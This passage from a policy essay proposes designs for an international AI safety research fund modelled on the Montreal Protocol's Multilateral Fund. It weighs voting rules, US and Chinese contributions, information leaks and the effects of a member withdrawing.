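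Later checks on other gases had mixed results. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* reported that eastern China's emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023. But *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, more than a decade after the deadline for ending most uses that release it into the air. Factories are still allowed to use it to make other chemicals, so some of these emissions may have been legal.

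### What an AI fund could copy

The Multilateral Fund paid for adoption, which AI research grants usually do not. An AI fund could do the same on a small scale. For example, it could offer a Chinese university $2 million to test every leading open-weight model released in China and publish the results. The university would get half the money up front and the rest after a laboratory abroad had downloaded some of the same models and got similar results.

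Like the air-sampling stations, the foreign laboratory could run its checks without China's permission, but only on models that developers had released. Nobody outside a company can test a model it keeps private, and testing published weights does not reveal how the developer trained them. To check private models and training methods, an AI fund would have to rely on inspections or on verification methods that do not yet exist.

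The fund would also need to avoid paying developers for each dangerous behaviour they removed, because that would give them an incentive to report more such behaviours, just as Chinese ministries had an incentive to overstate their industries' use of the chemicals. A flat payment for carrying out an agreed set of tests would avoid this problem.

Small companies could be a weak point. In the 1990s more than 1,000 small Chinese foam makers received nothing from the Multilateral Fund, and many had not heard of it. Investigators later found the illegal CFC-11 in the foam industry, though there is no proof that the same firms were responsible. An AI programme that reached only Alibaba and DeepSeek could likewise miss the many smaller firms that modify their models.

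An AI safety fund would lack two things that helped the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, but an AI fund that publishes its results would have little to withhold from outsiders. China was also much poorer in 1991, and the grants covered costs that its industries did not want to bear. Its large AI companies can already pay for their own safety tests.

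### Five designs

The fund's founders could combine money, votes and access in many ways. Five designs cover most of the realistic choices:

- A universal fund would collect compulsory contributions from every member, China included, and treat all members alike.
- An open-results allied fund would keep China out but publish everything it paid for.
- An allied fund with entry terms would start in the same way and state in advance what China had to do to join.
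- Under joint calls, national funds would invite applications together, and each would pay only its own country's researchers.
- Under a split arrangement, a universal fund would support only verification and protocols, which are among the safer subjects to share, while a separate allied fund paid for sensitive work.

| Design | Which of the five rights a rival gets | What can leak | Who can block a grant | If a main payer leaves |
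|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal fund | All five | Unpublished results and know-how on any subject | Depends on the voting rule; perhaps the largest payer alone | All subjects lose money |
| Open-results allied fund | None | Only what everyone can read | Allies | The loss of an ally hurts; a rival has nothing to withdraw |
| Allied fund with entry terms | None at first, all five after entry | Little at first, then as in a universal fund | Allies, then the rival too | As in an allied fund before entry, and a universal fund after |
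| Joint calls | Pays and votes only on its own side; its researchers work in joint projects and see their results early | Know-how and results from joint projects | Either side | Its researchers lose their money, and the other side's continue |
| Split arrangement | All five in the universal fund, none in the allied one | Details of chips and data-centre security; anything that staff carry between the funds | Groups of members in the universal fund; allies in the other | Verification may lose its purpose; the allied fund suffers only if an ally leaves |

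A universal fund has the simplest rules and would give Chinese officials the most reason to defend the work at home. It would also expose more sensitive information than the other options, unless it avoided subjects such as biological weapons altogether. If votes were proportional to contributions and grants needed a two-thirds majority, the United States, paying 40% of the imaginary budget, could block any grant alone. If each of 20 members had one vote instead, it would need six others to vote with it.

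The open-results allied fund could start soonest, since its members already trust one another fairly well. But it would have to turn down work too dangerous to publish, and China would have little reason to accept the fund's verification devices.

Entry terms could make China's exclusion temporary. The allies might require Chinese developers to publish the results of agreed safety tests, let an outside laboratory repeat some of them, and deposit China's first-year contribution in advance. They would also have to settle who decides whether China has met the terms. If every member had to agree, one government could keep China out forever, and Beijing would probably see the offer as insincere. The offer would be more credible if a technical panel confirmed that China had met the terms and China then joined unless two-thirds of the members objected.

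A fund's terms can also exclude a state that needs help to meet them. Zhao and Ortolano describe this problem in the ozone programme. China did not want to accept limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide, until it had tested alternatives on its own farms, but it could not get full funding for those tests until it accepted the limits. The Multilateral Fund eased the problem by paying for two preparatory projects. An allied AI fund could similarly pay Chinese testers to learn the fund's methods before China joined.

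Joint calls would not pool money, but they would raise the fewest legal problems, because an American agency would not have to pay a Chinese laboratory or accept Chinese money. Export controls would still apply to what the researchers shared.

Separate reviews could make joint funding calls very selective. If the American and Chinese panels each accepted 30% of applications and judged them independently, only 9% would pass both. A single joint panel would avoid this, but each government would then have to pay for projects its own reviewers might have rejected.

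China would need a fund to act as the partner, and it could create one. In October 2021 it announced that it would put 1.5 billion yuan into a fund to protect biodiversity in developing countries, and the fund opened in May 2024, according to China Daily, a state newspaper. That is a useful precedent for China committing money, but the fund took about two and a half years to open.

### The split arrangement with $500 million

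If the founders put $100 million a year into the universal fund and $400 million into the allied one, the universal fund could make 50 grants a year and the allied fund 200, at an average of $2 million per grant.

The universal fund has 14 members in two groups. The first is the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The second is China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States pays $30 million and China pays $27 million, which is close to the ratio of their UN contributions. The other 12 members pay a combined $43 million. Only the first group belongs to the allied fund, to which the United States pays $170 million and the other six members pay a combined $230 million.

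| | Universal fund | Allied fund |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Verification and protocols | Sensitive research |
| United States pays | $30 million | $170 million |
| China pays | $27 million | Nothing |
| Others pay | $43 million | $230 million |
| Average grants a year | 50 | 200 |

The universal fund uses the Multilateral Fund's voting rule, so a disputed grant needs ten of 14 votes, including at least four from each group. If votes were weighted by contributions instead, grants would be much easier to block. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States could block any grant with the help of one member that paid an average share, and China could with the help of two such members.

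Suppose a team from Cambridge and Tsinghua applies for $2 million to study whether a monitoring device on AI chips could miss a large training run. The expert panel likes the proposal. The American government objects because the team wants detailed drawings of a recent American chip, and it persuades Japan and South Korea to vote against the grant. The grant still passes by 11 votes to three, winning four of the American group's seven votes.

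If Britain also objects, the grant still has ten votes but fails because only three are from the American group. The team can reapply with a plan to use an older chip whose design is less sensitive. China could block a project it opposed in the same way if it persuaded three others in its group, but neither government can stop a grant alone.

The board's approval of a grant would not override national law. If the drawings were controlled technology, the United States could still refuse an export licence. The fund's staff should therefore check for legal problems before the vote, so that governments do not use up goodwill on projects that cannot go ahead.

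A year or two later, a new dispute leads the United States to leave the universal fund without notice, and the fund's income falls from $100 million to $70 million. The damage depends on how the fund has been paying its grants.

If each grant lasts three years and the fund sets aside the whole amount at the start, current projects keep their funding when income falls by 30%, and the fund can make 35 new grants a year instead of 50. But if it has been paying in equal yearly instalments out of each year's income, it already owes about $67 million to projects from the previous two years. That leaves a little over $3 million for first instalments, enough to start only five new grants, a 90% drop.

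Setting the whole amount aside would usually leave the fund holding about $100 million for later instalments, which a hostile government might try to freeze. Governments may also dislike seeing a year's budget sit in the bank. An independent trustee in a neutral country would reduce the risk of a freeze. The Pandemic Fund is a model for using a trustee. Its trustee is the World Bank, and both the Bank and the fund's governing board must approve new kinds of contributor.

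An American withdrawal would also undermine the work on verification, because a device that only China trusted could not verify an agreement between the two countries. The remaining members could keep the device designs public and continue work on incident reporting, hoping that the United States would return, as it has to other bodies it left.

If China left instead, the universal fund would lose $27 million a year and the allied fund would lose nothing. If the United States left both funds, the allied fund would fall to $230 million, enough for 115 average grants. Splitting the money therefore protects most of the research from a quarrel with China, but not from the loss of the largest ally.

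### Objections to giving a rival a vote

Critics may fear that China would capture the agenda. In this arrangement it would need nine other votes to fund a project it wanted, including four from the American group. It could block projects more easily, because Brazil and Kenya already belong to WAICO, the organisation that China hosts in Shanghai, and Beijing might need only one more partner. Both countries have their own interests and would not automatically vote with China. Even so, the fund might gradually stop considering subjects that China disliked. The United States could put similar pressure on its allies.

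One partial remedy is to keep the board out of decisions on individual grants. The board could set each subject's budget once a year and let the expert panel choose the projects, voting on a particular grant only if five members asked it to. Publishing the panel's rankings would also make it easier to see when governments had blocked good proposals.

A board that includes rivals might also agree slowly or only on harmless work, but the Multilateral Fund's record suggests that this isn't inevitable. Its committee meets two or three times a year, and the fund has approved 10,584 projects since 1991, or about 300 a year. Its members had an easier task, though, because the treaty already listed the chemicals to replace. A verification fund would have to decide what to verify, which is much more political. Its founders could list the first subjects in the founding agreement and require both groups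 to approve any additions.

Others might say that information would leak between the two funds. The same experts could review applications for both, and a scientist in the allied fund might discuss a sensitive result with a colleague from the universal one. The funds could use different reviewers and computers, but few people specialize in verification. The funds would do better to leave the most dangerous material, such as biological test questions, to national laboratories.

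Beijing might reject the split arrangement as second-class membership. It would pay $27 million without getting access to four-fifths of the research budget, and its main complaint is unequal access to technology. In return, it would get an equal vote on methods that might one day be used to inspect its own data centres. That might be enough if China expects an agreement that needs inspections. If it does not, joint calls would require less from it and could begin with a few million dollars from each side.

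The case for including Russia is weaker in almost every respect. At the UN ratio, Russia would owe the universal fund about $2.8 million, enough for one average grant, and sanctions would make the payment hard to accept. If Russia took one of the other seats in China's group, Beijing might need only two more votes to block a grant. The fund could still ask Russian experts to review its published designs without giving Russia a vote.
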